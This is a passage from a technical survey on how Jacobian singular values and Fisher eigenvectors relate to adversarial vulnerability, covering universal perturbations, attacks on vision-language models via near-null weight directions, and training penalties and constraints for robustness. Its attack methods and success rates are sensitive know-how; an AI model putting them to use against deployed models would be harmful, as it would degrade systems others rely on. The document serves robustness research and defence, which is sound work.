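The input direction that changes the logits most can be completely different from the one that most easily changes the predicted class. For example, a classifier with two inputs might have a Jacobian with rows (10, 1) and (10, −1), whose singular values are 14.1 and 1.41. The top singular direction is the first input, which changes both logits equally and so never changes the predicted class. The classifier is vulnerable along the bottom singular direction, which is the second input. If the first logit leads by 0.5, lowering the second input by 0.25 makes the two logits tie.

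### One perturbation for many images

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, found small perturbations that each make a classifier mislabel most natural images. Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for such perturbations among singular vectors. They reasoned that a perturbation that strongly disturbs a hidden layer for a whole batch of images will probably change the labels too, so they stacked the layer's Jacobians for all the images into one tall matrix A and maximised ‖Aε‖_q over perturbations ε with a fixed p-norm.

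With p = q = 2, the solution is the ordinary top singular vector of A. Universal perturbations usually have a limit on the change to each pixel value, which corresponds to p = ∞, so Khrulkov and Oseledets chose p = ∞ and q = 10. They used a generalised power method, which for p = ∞ repeats the step

ε ← sign(Aᵀψ(Aε)),

where ψ raises the absolute value of each entry to the power q − 1 and keeps its sign. Every pixel value then changes by the full permitted amount, up or down. For a batch of 64 images, A could take up about 30 TB, but the method needs only products with A and Aᵀ.

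Khrulkov and Oseledets computed each perturbation from 64 ImageNet photographs, scaled it to 10 brightness levels out of 255, and measured its fooling rate, the share of images whose predicted label changed, on 50,000 photographs. The highest rate was 52% for VGG-16, 60% for VGG-19 and 44% for ResNet50. With 16 images instead of 64, the rate on VGG-19 was still 56%. The earlier method of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues reached about 20% with 128 images and needed about 3,000 to reach 60%.

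A larger singular value did not reliably go with a higher fooling rate:

| Layer | VGG-16: singular value | VGG-16: fooling rate | VGG-19: singular value | VGG-19: fooling rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second block, pooling | 1,166 | 52% | 785 | 60% |
| Third block, first convolution | 2,200 | 39% | 1,275 | 33% |
| Third block, second convolution | 3,147 | 50% | 1,601 | 50% |
| Third block, third convolution | 6,283 | 50% | 3,064 | 52% |

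In both networks, the layer with the smallest value gave the most damaging perturbation. Values are hard to compare across layers, which differ in number of units and activation scale. Khrulkov and Oseledets suggest that the values roughly indicate which networks are more vulnerable, since they are generally largest in VGG-19 and smallest in ResNet50. But in all four layers in the table, VGG-16 has values 1.5 to 2 times those of VGG-19, although its highest fooling rate is lower than VGG-19's.

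The best perturbation from VGG-19 also fooled VGG-16 on 60% of images and ResNet50 on 47%, more than the best perturbations computed from the singular vectors of those networks' own hidden layers. Khrulkov and Oseledets suggest that different networks all learn to detect edges, so edge-like noise fools all of them. *Sparse and Transferable Universal Singular Vectors Attack* (2024) later developed a sparse version of the method.

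A Euclidean singular vector or gradient can be a poor attack when the change to each pixel value is limited. Suppose the gradient of the logit gap has one entry of 10 and 3,071 entries of 0.1, and the attack may change each pixel value by at most ε. A perturbation proportional to the gradient, with its largest entry equal to ε, closes the gap by about 13ε. Changing every pixel value by ε in the right direction closes it by about 317ε. The best perturbation is harder to find for a whole vector of outputs. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, list this problem as NP-hard for p = ∞ and q = 2, so the generalised power method may stop at a local optimum.

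### The top Fisher eigenvector

Raising all the logits equally does not affect the input Fisher matrix F, so its top eigenvector v avoids the failure in the two-input example. Zhao, Fletcher and colleagues (2018) used v as a perturbation in *The Adversarial Attack and Detection under the Fisher Information Metric*. Zhang and colleagues call it the worst-case perturbation, because small steps along it change the predicted probabilities most. But the quadratic approximation gives v and −v the same score, even if one makes the network more confident in the correct answer. Zhao and colleagues therefore chose the sign that raised the loss.

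On MNIST, an image had to move an average distance of 1.80 along the eigenvector before the network's answer changed, compared with 2.11 along the gradient of the loss. The corresponding distances were 1.06 and 1.11 on CIFAR-10, and 0.47 and 0.48 on ImageNet. The distance along the eigenvector was therefore 15% shorter on MNIST, 5% shorter on CIFAR-10 and 2% shorter on ImageNet.

The small differences are unsurprising. With two classes, F has only one non-zero eigenvalue, and its eigenvector is the direction of the loss gradient. With more classes, the top eigenvector can differ from the gradient direction, but the two remain close if the network is confident and one other class has most of the remaining probability.

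Zhao and colleagues also plotted the top eigenvalue against the smallest successful perturbation for 800 images from MNIST and CIFAR-10. The perturbation size fell roughly linearly as the logarithm of the eigenvalue rose, which they interpret as evidence that the eigenvalue measures local vulnerability. However, a two-class linear classifier would produce nearly the same pattern, even though its Jacobian is the same at every image. If the gradient of its logit gap has length 10, an image with a margin of 5 has an eigenvalue of 0.66 and is 0.5 from the boundary, while an image with a margin of 10 has an eigenvalue of 0.0045 and is 1.0 from the boundary. Differences in margin could therefore explain much of the correlation without any difference in the Jacobian.

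Tron, Couellan and Puechmorel (2022), in *Canonical foliations of neural networks*, give an example in which a step along the top eigenvector crosses a boundary but fails to change the label. They trained a small network on the exclusive-or problem, where opposite corners of a square have the same label. Near the centre, a straight step along this eigenvector usually moved a point from one corner's region into the opposite corner's. They then split the step in two, recomputing F after 60% of the permitted distance. On 5,000 random points, this raised the fooling rate by up to about half a percentage point over the whole square and almost one point near the centre.

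The second step helped more on MNIST, but only at intermediate distances. It made little difference for small perturbations because the straight line was already a good approximation. Tron and colleagues conclude that neither approximation makes sense for very large perturbations.

### How closely ordinary attacks follow the singular vectors

Roth and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, adversarial training is equivalent to penalising a norm of the Jacobian. They also compared ordinary attacks directly with the Jacobian's singular vectors. They trained a seven-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and ran ten-step projected gradient attacks on it. For 200 test images, they computed all the singular vectors of the Jacobian of the last hidden layer. The perturbations aligned strongly with the leading singular vectors and less with those further down the spectrum. There was no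 such alignment with the singular vectors of a random network, so the alignment depends on what the network has learned.

Some of the alignment arises because every gradient the attack follows has the form Jᵀu, and multiplying by Jᵀ weights each vᵢ by σᵢ. If the two singular values are 10 and 1, a vector u that weights both output directions equally still produces a gradient whose cosine similarity with v₁ is 0.995. The alignment shows that attacks exploit strongly stretched directions, but not that v₁ by itself is the best attack.

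An attack that targets particular wrong answers needs more than one singular vector. Paniagua, Savadikar and Wu (2025), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Formed by Iteratively Learning Linear Combinations*, studied attacks that force up to 30 chosen classes to the top of a classifier's ranking in a chosen order. They built the perturbations from iteratively optimised combinations of the right singular vectors of a Jacobian from image to logits. Their method consistently outperformed the previous best on four ImageNet models (two convolutional networks and two vision transformers).

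The singular vectors at the original image also become less relevant as the attack moves away from it. Roth and colleagues found that the largest singular value of an ordinarily trained network grew near a test image. Zhao and colleagues also saw the Fisher eigenvalues rise along their perturbations.

### Low-rank perturbations

If a few directions account for most of a network's sensitivity, successful perturbations should have a simple structure. In *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues (2025) argue that compressing a network can increase this concentration. For example, a weight matrix with 100 singular values of 1 has a Frobenius norm of 10 and a spectral norm of 1, but a matrix with the same Frobenius norm and only one non-zero singular value has a spectral norm of 10. In their experiments, compressible networks were more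 vulnerable to attack, even after adversarial training, and compressibility contributed to universal perturbations.

Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation*, argue that adversarial perturbations are low-rank in general. In the linear approximation, the shortest perturbation that closes a margin m is

δ = m w / ‖w‖²,

where w is the rival class's row of J minus the correct class's row. This δ lies in the row space of J, the set of all combinations of its rows, which has at most as many dimensions as there are classes. For ImageNet that is 1,000 dimensions out of 150,528. Every step of a gradient attack also lies in the row space at the current image. But the row space changes as the image moves, so ten steps could span up to 10,000 dimensions.

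Liu and colleagues then measured the perturbations that two attacks produced for 1,000 images on ResNet-50, EfficientNet and a vision transformer. They appear to have computed the singular values of each colour channel, treated as a matrix, rather than those of the Jacobian. About 70% of the relative changes in these singular values were close to zero on ImageNet, and about 80% on a collection of bird photographs. The rank of a colour channel's perturbation is different from the rank in their proof. A perturbation in the row space of J can look like noise, which has full rank as a matrix, and a smooth perturbation can lie outside the row space.

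They also kept only the top 20% of each perturbation's singular values, and the median length of the attacks rose 7%, from 2.27 to 2.44. Removing singular values always shortens a perturbation, so they presumably lengthened the reduced perturbations until the attacks worked again. In pure noise, the top 20% of singular values would hold only about 54% of the squared length. If the gradient of a linear classifier were such noise, the reduced perturbation would have to be about 37% longer than the original to work. Viewed as images, adversarial perturbations are thus considerably simpler than noise, but this does not show how many singular directions of J they use.

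Different networks seem to share some of this structure. Liu and colleagues trained a model on one network's gradients to generate a restricted set of search directions for attacking a different network on different images. Attacks without access to the target's gradients succeeded with smaller perturbations when they searched only these directions.

### Near-null directions in vision-language models

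In *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* (2026), Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Callies and colleagues analysed the weight matrices of intermediate layers in three models that answer questions about images: Gemma 3, Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-1.5. They seem to reach the opposite conclusion, that small singular values are the weak point, but these are singular values of the weight matrices, not of the end-to-end Jacobian. A near-null direction of such a matrix has a singular value close to zero, so the layer almost erases any signal along it.

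Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues altered 100 images so that the hidden representations in selected layers moved towards the near-null directions. They compared each model's description of the altered image with its description of the original. On all three models, the descriptions changed more than under six other attacks. On Qwen2.5-VL, moving the representations towards the top singular directions instead caused only minor damage. An existing attack that did not target near-null directions also moved representations towards them in some feed-forward layers, though not in attention layers.

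These results are compatible with the importance of large singular values. Suppose a layer has singular values of 10 and 0.001. If an attack turns the layer's input from the first right singular vector to the second, the length of the output falls from 10 to 0.001. The input ends up in a near-null direction, but the output changes greatly because the attack has removed the component that the layer amplified most. By contrast, a small change to the image along a near-null direction of the end-to-end Jacobian would barely affect the network's output.

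Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues say their attack damages Qwen2.5-VL especially badly because it has the highest proportion of near-null directions, but their figures do not support this. The smallest singular value is below 0.001 in 28% of the matrices they examined in LLaVA-1.5 and 25% of those in Qwen2.5-VL. Yet on one measure of similarity between descriptions, their attack beat the strongest alternative by at most 7% on LLaVA-1.5 and by 8% to 20% on Qwen2.5-VL. The 28% and 25% figures also count matrices with at least one near-null direction, not the number of such directions in each matrix.

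## Training experiments that shrink the Jacobian

Training experiments test whether a large Jacobian causes vulnerability. Researchers train the same architecture on the same images with and without a penalty on sensitivity, then attack both networks. This is a more direct test than comparing existing networks, which cannot establish causation because the networks also differ in other ways. The results can still be hard to interpret, because a penalty can shrink the margin along with the Jacobian, and it can hinder a particular attack without making the network more robust.

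### The penalties and their cost

In all of the experiments, the researchers minimised the usual classification loss plus λ times a penalty, where λ is a number they chose. Jakubovitz and Giryes (2018), in *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization*, penalised the Frobenius norm of the Jacobian of the logits. Hoffman and colleagues penalised the square of that norm, which they estimated from random projections. Johansson and colleagues penalised the spectral norm, and Roth and colleagues penalised its square.

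An older method, which Johansson and colleagues credit to Yoshida and Miyato (2017), penalizes the sum of the squared spectral norms of the layers' weight matrices, without using J. These norms are the same for every image, so they need to be calculated only once per batch, but penalizing them controls only the loose product bound on the norm of J.

In *Jacobian Adversarially Regularized Networks for Robustness*, Chan, Tay and colleagues (2019) tried to change what the derivatives look like rather than how large they are. Their method, JARN, is described below.

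| Penalty | Term added to the loss | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Frobenius norm (Hoffman and colleagues) | Average of the squared norm over the batch | 1.3 to 2 times ordinary training |
| Spectral norm (Johansson and colleagues) | Average norm over the batch | One forward and one backward product per step; slightly slower than the layer-wise penalty |
| Spectral norm (Roth and colleagues) | Average of the squared norm | Same as adversarial training with an iterative attack |
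| Layer-wise spectral norm | Sum of the squared norms of the weight matrices | One power iteration per matrix |
| Image-like gradients (Chan and colleagues) | Loss of a second network that judges the gradients | 217 seconds per epoch, against 704 for adversarial training with a seven-step attack |

Jakubovitz and Giryes report that their method adds one backpropagation step per iteration, but computing the exact Jacobian norm requires the gradients of all ten logits. They limited the total computation by adding the penalty only in a second phase, after normal training.

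### The Frobenius penalty

Jakubovitz and Giryes measured robustness with DeepFool, an attack that treats the nearby decision boundaries as flat, steps towards the closest one and repeats until the predicted class changes. The table gives the average length of the successful perturbation as a percentage of the image's length.

| Training | MNIST accuracy | MNIST Frobenius norm | MNIST distance | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 distance |
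|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 99.08% | 0.140 | 20.7% | 88.79% | 1.21% |
| Adversarial training | 99.03% | 0.141 | 22.4% | 88.88% | 1.23% |
| Jacobian penalty | 98.44% | 0.0315 | 34.2% | 89.16% | 3.42% |
| Both | 98.00% | 0.0301 | 36.3% | 88.49% | 6.03% |

On MNIST, the penalty reduced the Jacobian norm to less than a quarter of its original value, but the distance to the decision boundary rose by only 66%. To a first approximation, this distance is proportional to the margin divided by the size of the derivatives, so it would have more than quadrupled if the margins had stayed the same. The margins therefore probably shrank to about 40% of their original size. Much of the fall in the norm may come from smaller logits, which do not improve robustness.

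Adversarial training, which trains on attacked images with their correct labels, lowered the norm from 0.188 to 0.143 at images perturbed by DeepFool, but did not lower it at ordinary test images. The penalised network's norm rose from 0.0315 at the original images to 0.055 at the perturbed ones, which was still much lower than in the other two networks.

Jakubovitz and Giryes also compared their penalty with cross-Lipschitz regularisation, which penalises differences between the logits' gradients. With ten classes, both penalties can be computed from the same ten gradients, because the cross-Lipschitz sum over all pairs of classes is proportional to the squared Frobenius norm of J after subtracting the average logit from each logit. The paper nevertheless describes cross-Lipschitz regularisation as needing more computation, because ten classes have 45 pairs. Jakubovitz and Giryes's penalty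 also suppresses changes that raise all logits equally, even though such changes cannot alter the predicted class.

The Frobenius penalty nevertheless did better on MNIST, with a distance of 34.2% against 29.0% for the other penalty. Part of the gap comes from the training procedure, since the Frobenius network was trained in two phases and the other network was trained with its penalty throughout. When the other network was also trained in two phases, it reached 30.0%. The remaining gap may come from a difference in penalty strength, as the Frobenius network was also slightly less accurate.

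Results against other attacks were less uniform. The Frobenius penalty beat the alternatives against the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which changes every pixel value by the same amount in a single step. Against an attack that alters one pixel at a time, the Frobenius penalty did best on CIFAR-10, but on MNIST it did worse than a penalty on the gradient of the loss.

Hoffman and colleagues reduced the norm much further with a Jacobian penalty. On MNIST it fell from 32.9 to 1.1, while accuracy was 98.9% without the penalty and 99.0% with it. On CIFAR-10 the norm of a small convolutional network fell from 115.1 to 4.0, and accuracy fell from 76.8% to 75.4%. Dropout alone raised accuracy to 80.7% but raised the norm to 184.2. Combining dropout, a penalty on large weights and the Jacobian penalty gave an accuracy of 78.6% and a norm of 5.2.

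The penalised MNIST networks withstood random noise, projected gradient descent (PGD) and the Carlini–Wagner (CW) attack better than the others. Hoffman and colleagues report that a stronger penalty generally increases robustness and lowers accuracy, but can typically double the distance to a successful attack before accuracy falls much. On ImageNet, where they trained one network per penalty strength, the penalty improved robustness to both attacks but not visibly to random noise.

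They also found that the penalty alone outperformed adversarial training, but the adversarial training was weak. It used single-step attacks that changed each pixel value by at most 0.01, whereas the PGD test allowed changes of up to 32/255, or about 0.125. In Jakubovitz and Giryes' experiments, adversarial training barely increased the DeepFool distance. Neither result shows that a Jacobian penalty is better than adversarial training with a strong attack.

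### The exact spectral norm against the layer-wise bound

Johansson and colleagues tested whether penalising the spectral norm of J works better than penalising the layers' norms. They trained five networks per setting on CIFAR-10 and on two sets of small greyscale images, KMNIST (handwritten Japanese characters) and FashionMNIST (clothing). For each penalty they kept the settings with the lowest average validation loss.

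| Penalty | CIFAR-10 accuracy | KMNIST accuracy | FashionMNIST accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral norm of J | 90.20% | 96.61% | 91.10% |
| Frobenius norm of J | 90.21% | 96.39% | 91.00% |
| Layer-wise spectral norm | 89.37% | 95.72% | 90.66% |
| Weight decay | 89.94% | 95.58% | 90.64% |
| None | 88.59% | 94.36% | 90.35% |

Every penalty improved accuracy on ordinary images. This partly reflects how the settings were chosen, since a penalty strong enough to reduce accuracy would usually have been rejected. The result therefore does not show that robustness can be greatly increased without reducing accuracy.

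They tested robustness on KMNIST and FashionMNIST with three attacks: PGD, a variant of PGD that maximises the change in the predicted probabilities, and Square, which searches at random and uses no gradients. The spectral penalty did best against both forms of PGD on KMNIST, but no penalty was consistently the best, and each one except weight decay won in at least one combination of attack and dataset. The spectral and Frobenius penalties nearly tied, which is unsurprising if one singular value dominates, because the two norms are then almost equal.

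### Adversarial training as a penalty on the Jacobian

Roth and colleagues proved that one form of adversarial training is the same as penalising an operator norm of J. This norm, ‖J‖_{p,q}, is the largest factor by which J can stretch an input change, with the input change measured in the p-norm and the resulting output change in the q-norm. When p = q = 2, it is the spectral norm.

Their theorem concerns piecewise-linear networks and an attack that tries to move the logits as far as possible, so that it maximises ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖_q over all δ with a p-norm of at most ε. If no unit switches on or off within that distance of x, then f(x + δ) − f(x) is exactly Jδ. The largest possible movement is therefore

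ε‖J‖_{p,q}.

Training against this attack adds λε‖J‖_{p,q} to the loss. The earlier toy network's Jacobian has a spectral norm of 10.02, so an attack of length 0.1 can move the logits by 1.002. Training would reduce this change in the logits.

The other part of the proof shows how the attack finds δ. Each step computes the change in the logits, Jδ, and multiplies a rescaled version of it by Jᵀ to get the next direction. As the step size tends to infinity, projecting back to the permitted distance leaves only the latest direction, so the attack performs the same calculations as power iteration, or its generalisation to other norms. The theorem covers p and q equal to 1, 2 or infinity.

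In practice, adversarial training usually meets none of these conditions. Its steps are finite, its perturbations switch units on and off, and it normally chooses those perturbations to maximise the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. Roth and colleagues therefore tested whether the equivalence held approximately on CIFAR-10, using a seven-layer convolutional network and a larger residual network. They chose each penalty's strength so that the network matched the adversarially trained one in accuracy on unaltered images. This made the comparison fairer, because a defence can often gain robustness by giving up accuracy.

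Networks trained with the spectral penalty and with adversarial training had nearly the same accuracy under attacks of increasing size, and both were far more robust than ordinarily trained networks. The two methods also produced matching spectra, and in the seven-layer network both greatly reduced the singular values of the last hidden layer's Jacobian. With either method, the largest singular value stayed low as an image moved in the direction of an attack, but it grew in the ordinary network. Neither method made the pattern of active units more stable near random inputs that did not resemble photographs.

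Roth and colleagues found that the layer-wise penalty had almost no effect on the singular values or on robustness, even with ten power iterations per training step instead of one. This seems to conflict with Johansson and colleagues, who found that it protected about as well as the exact penalty. Batch normalisation may explain the difference, because its rescaling lets a layer's weights shrink without changing what the network computes. Roth and colleagues' networks used batch normalisation, but the small networks that Johansson and colleagues tested against attacks did not.

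If the equivalence holds, a spectral penalty should not outperform adversarial training, and in these experiments it did not. It also required no less computation. The approximate linearity that supports the equivalence comes partly from training. The two robust networks were nearly linear over the distances used in the attack, but the ordinary network was much less linear. The theorem may therefore be more accurate late in adversarial training than early on.

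Cross-entropy leads to a different penalty, on the length of the loss gradient with respect to the input. For a correct label y and predicted probabilities p, this gradient is Jᵀ(p − e_y), where e_y has a one in position y and zeros elsewhere. A small attack of length ε raises the loss by up to about ε times the gradient's length. Drucker and Le Cun's double backpropagation minimises this gradient, which controls only one combination of the rows of J.

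### Gradients that look like images

In adversarially trained classifiers, the gradient of the loss often resembles the input image, while in ordinary classifiers it looks like noise. Chan and colleagues asked whether training a network to have image-like gradients would make it robust. In their method, JARN, a small adaptor network converts the gradient into an image, and a discriminator network learns to distinguish this image from real training images. The classifier learns both to label images correctly and to fool the discriminator. They added random noise to the training images and used JARN only in the last quarter of training.

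Their theoretical argument is weak because it relies on an upper bound. The distance to the decision boundary, as estimated from the gradients, is at most the alignment between the image and the gradient plus another term. Better alignment raises this bound but does not force the distance to increase.

The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value.

| Training | No attack | FGSM | PGD, 5 steps | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
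|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.0% | 13.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Random noise | 94.0% | 67.4% | 44.6% | 19.7% | 7.5% |
| Double backpropagation | 95.7% | 28.3% | 0.05% | 0% | 0% |
| JARN | 93.9% | 67.2% | 50.0% | 27.6% | 15.5% |
| Adversarial, one-step attack | 91.7% | 94.5% | 0.25% | 0.02% | 0.01% |
| Adversarial, seven-step attack | 87.3% | 56.2% | 55.5% | 47.3% | 45.9% |
| JARN with one-step attack | 84.8% | 65.7% | 60.1% | 51.8% | 46.7% |

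JARN lowered ordinary accuracy by about one percentage point, and its accuracy under the strongest attack was 15.5%. Random noise alone gave 7.5%, so about half of the gain may come from the noise in JARN's training. JARN's accuracy was still falling quickly between 10 and 20 attack steps, which suggests that a longer attack would reduce it further, while the accuracy of the network trained on seven-step attacks had nearly levelled off. Combining JARN with one-step adversarial training matched that network's robustness in less than half the training time, but lowered ordinary accuracy by another 2.5 points.

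Chan and colleagues conclude that making gradients resemble images improves robustness more than making them small. However, their double backpropagation network is a poor test of small gradients because its penalty may have been too weak. It was more accurate than the ordinary network, whereas the robust networks all lost accuracy. Roth and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing networks with matched accuracies.

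### Whether the protection is real

A network that resists one attack may still fail against another. The network trained on one-step attacks was more accurate on images altered by FGSM than on the originals, yet five steps of PGD reduced its accuracy to 0.25%. Networks trained with Jacobian penalties could have a similar weakness, because the penalties are usually computed at the training images themselves. A network could satisfy them by having a small Jacobian at each image and a large one a short distance away, which is a form of gradient masking.

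Johansson and colleagues challenged the common explanation that the penalties make a network robust by enlarging the regions in which it gives the same answer. Hoffman and colleagues had proposed this after finding that the penalty enlarges those regions. Johansson and colleagues measured the regions around thousands of test images by sampling points on spheres of different sizes centred on each image and finding the smallest sphere with a point that the network classified differently. On FashionMNIST, the spectral and Frobenius penalties produced larger regions on average than the other methods. On KMNIST, all the regularised networks had regions of similar size but differed in robustness, and weight decay protected poorly despite its large regions.

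They call the reasoning from large regions misleading, but do not say that the protection itself is an illusion. They suggest that a smooth loss with large gradients makes it easy for an attack to climb towards a wrong answer, so the shape of the loss matters as well as the distance to the boundary. They do not test this hypothesis separately.

Their measurements have another possible explanation. Random directions are a poor way to find the nearest boundary, just as they are a poor way to find the largest singular value. For a flat boundary and an image with 784 pixels, the best of 1,000 random directions would typically reach the boundary at about nine times the shortest distance. The sampled regions could therefore look equally large even if the networks differed greatly in their distance to the boundary along the direction an attacker would choose. If so, the shortest distance to the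 boundary may still explain robustness.

Some evidence suggests that the protection is real. The Square attack uses no gradients, so small or misleading gradients cannot defeat it directly, and Johansson and colleagues found that some Jacobian penalties helped against it. Roth and colleagues showed that the largest singular value remained low along the attack's path, which is evidence against a flat spot surrounded by steep slopes. They used ten attack steps by default and say that their conclusions also held with more.

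Chan and colleagues tested JARN for gradient masking by attacking it with perturbations computed on another network. If masking were keeping direct attacks from finding harmful perturbations, these transferred ones should do more damage. With 20 steps of PGD, JARN's accuracy was 76.7% under perturbations from an adversarially trained network and 15.5% under the direct attack.

This result rules out only severe masking, because a direct attack can be better than a transferred one and still miss many harmful changes. Perturbations from a second JARN network, trained from a different starting point, reduced accuracy to 17.4%. Using the target's own gradients lowered accuracy by only about two more points, less than one might expect if those gradients were useful for finding harmful changes. On MNIST, JARN kept 98.1% accuracy under 40 steps of PGD that could change each pixel by 0.3 of the brightness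 range, compared with 98.8% without an attack. When a strong attack has so little effect, there is reason to try others, but the transfer test covered only CIFAR-10.

The CW attack that Hoffman and colleagues used had no limit on distance, so it should eventually fool any classifier, if necessary by turning the image into one of another class. For some CIFAR-10 images, it never fooled their ResNet-18. They had not tuned the attack carefully for that network, and the accuracy that remained at large distances reflects the attack's weakness more than the network's robustness.

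AutoAttack, introduced in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), later showed how common such overestimates were. It combines three gradient-based attacks with Square and counts an attack on an image as successful if any of the four fools the model. It found lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported in all but one case. The difference exceeded 10 percentage points in 13 of 49 cases and 30 points in 8. AutoAttack is not tailored to any particular defence, so an adaptive attack, which is, might lower the figures further. The robust accuracies from the Jacobian experiments are therefore best treated as upper limits, especially those measured with one-step attacks or with DeepFool alone.

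### Transformers and enforced limits

Penalising the Jacobian of a whole transformer takes a lot of computation, but one can penalise just the parts that make it large. Yudin and colleagues derived such a penalty, JaSMin, from their bound for self-attention. It acts on the norm of the softmax Jacobian, which is close to zero when a token attends almost entirely to one other, but is also small, about 1/n, when attention is spread evenly over n tokens. Training could therefore lower the penalty either by concentrating attention or by spreading it out.

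These two ways affect the rest of the bound differently, since it also contains the norm of the matrix of attention weights. That norm is 1 if every token spreads its attention evenly, but √n if all n tokens attend to the same one, which is about 14 for an image model with 197 tokens. A model can therefore have a very low JaSMin penalty and still be considerably sensitive to the single token that all the others attend to.

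A penalty only discourages sensitivity, whereas a constraint on the weights can guarantee a limit throughout training. Luo and colleagues describe several ways to keep a weight matrix W orthogonal, so that all its singular values equal 1. One of them, Björck orthogonalisation, in its simplest form repeats the step

W ← W(I + ½(I − WᵀW)).

Each iteration changes a singular value σ to σ(3 − σ²)/2, so 0.5 rises to 0.69, 0.87, 0.98 and then 0.999 over four iterations. If any singular value is too large, the matrix must first be scaled down, since a value of 3 would grow to 9 in magnitude. A network made only of orthogonal layers and rectified units has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so its certified radius is the margin divided by √2.

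Constraining the weights in this way is not enough in a transformer, because dot-product attention has no global Lipschitz constant. A designer must also limit the size of the tokens or replace the dot products, for example with Kim and colleagues' distance-based attention. Normalisation layers add sensitivity too, and the designer must account for it.

The residual connections need a limit too. If each of 24 blocks adds to its input x a function φ(x) with a Lipschitz constant of 1, the bound for the whole stack is 2²⁴, or about 17 million. Replacing x + φ(x) with the average of x and φ(x) lowers the bound to 1, but the direct contribution of the original input shrinks to 0.00000006 of its size after 24 blocks. Giving x a weight of 23/24 and φ(x) a weight of 1/24 keeps the bound at 1 and preserves 36% of that contribution, but each block can change the result much less.

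## Eigenvalues and growth rates in networks applied step after step

Unlike the classifiers in the training experiments, which process each image once, some networks apply the same map many times, feeding each output back in as the next input. Recurrent networks do this at every time step, looped transformers reuse one block of layers, equilibrium networks solve for a state that another step would not change, and image generators run a denoiser dozens or hundreds of times. The repeated map has a square Jacobian, whose eigenvalues determine whether a small disturbance eventually dies out, but not how large it gets first or how far the final output moves if someone alters the input.

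### Disturbances near a fixed point

A network that applies the same map f at every step replaces its internal state z with f(z, x), where x is the input. A fixed point z* is a state that the map leaves unchanged. If the state starts at z* + e, where e is a small vector, then after one step it differs from z* by about Je, where J is the Jacobian of f with respect to z at z*, and after k steps by about Jᵏe.

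If the spectral radius of J is below 1, Jᵏ shrinks to zero and the state returns to z*, provided the shift stays small enough for the linear approximation to hold. If the spectral radius is above 1, almost every small shift has a component that grows, and the state moves away from z*.

For the toy Jacobian J with rows (0.5, 10) and (0, 0.5), Jᵏ is 0.5ᵏ times the matrix with rows (1, 20k) and (0, 1). The factor 0.5ᵏ comes from the eigenvalues and eventually shrinks Jᵏ to zero, but the entry 20k, which comes from non-normality, keeps Jᵏ large for the first few steps.

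The growth lasts longer when the eigenvalues are closer to 1. Buehlmaier (2026), in *Spectral Margins and Memory Routing in Looped Transformers*, gives the example of a matrix with rows (0.9, 5) and (0, 0.9). One step stretches a change in the second coordinate about fivefold. The change grows to about 19 times its original size after nine or ten steps, and it drops below its original size only at step 55. This peak cannot be predicted from either the spectral radius of 0.9 or the one-step stretch of 5 alone.

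### Growth over a fixed number of steps

In a real network the state moves, so the Jacobian usually differs from step to step. Over T steps, a small disturbance is multiplied by the product

P = J_T ⋯ J₂J₁.

The finite-time Lyapunov exponents are the logarithms of this product's singular values, divided by the number of steps:

λᵢ = (1/T) ln σᵢ(P).

An exponent of 0.1 means that a disturbance in the corresponding direction grows by an average of about 10.5% per step. The ordinary Lyapunov exponent is the limit of the finite-time exponent as T goes to infinity. For the toy Jacobian applied at every step, this limit is ln 0.5, or about −0.69, but the finite-time exponents approach it slowly.

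| Steps | Largest possible amplification | Largest finite-time exponent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.02 | 2.31 |
| 2 | 10.01 | 1.15 |
| 4 | 5.00 | 0.40 |
| 8 | 0.63 | −0.06 |
| 16 | 0.005 | −0.33 |
| 32 | 0.00000015 | −0.49 |

If the network gives its answer after two steps, a disturbance can grow to ten times its original size by then, although from the eigenvalues alone we would expect it to shrink to a quarter.

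Multiplying many Jacobians together directly causes numerical trouble, because the columns all line up with the most stretched direction and the entries become too large or too small to store. The usual remedy, as in block power iteration, is a QR factorisation after every step, here with a running total of the logarithms:

```
Q ← n-by-k matrix with perpendicular unit columns
s₁, …, s_k ← 0
for t = 1 to T:
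    W ← J_t Q                  # k Jacobian-vector products
    Q, R ← QR factorisation of W
    for i = 1 to k:
        sᵢ ← sᵢ + ln |Rᵢᵢ|
return s₁/T, …, s_k/T
```

In *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, which treats the layers of a transformer as time steps, Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) credit this approach to Benettin and colleagues (1980) and Engelken and colleagues (2023).

The algorithm is reliable for long runs, but over a few steps the result depends on the initial Q. The toy Jacobian is already triangular, so if Q starts as the identity matrix, each R equals J and the algorithm returns −0.69 for both exponents at every T, missing the tenfold growth. If Q starts as the identity with its columns swapped, the first exponent after two steps is 1.15, as in the table. Power iteration on the whole product P, using forward and backward passes through all T steps, is a safer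 way to measure robustness over a short run.

### Layers as time steps

An ordinary deep network also applies one map after another, although each layer has its own weights. Treating depth as time helped researchers explain why very deep networks were hard to train. If each of 100 layers multiplies the size of a signal by 1.1, the signal grows by a factor of about 14,000. If each multiplies it by 0.9, only about 0.00003 of the signal remains. Gradients pass back through the same Jacobians, so they explode or vanish too.

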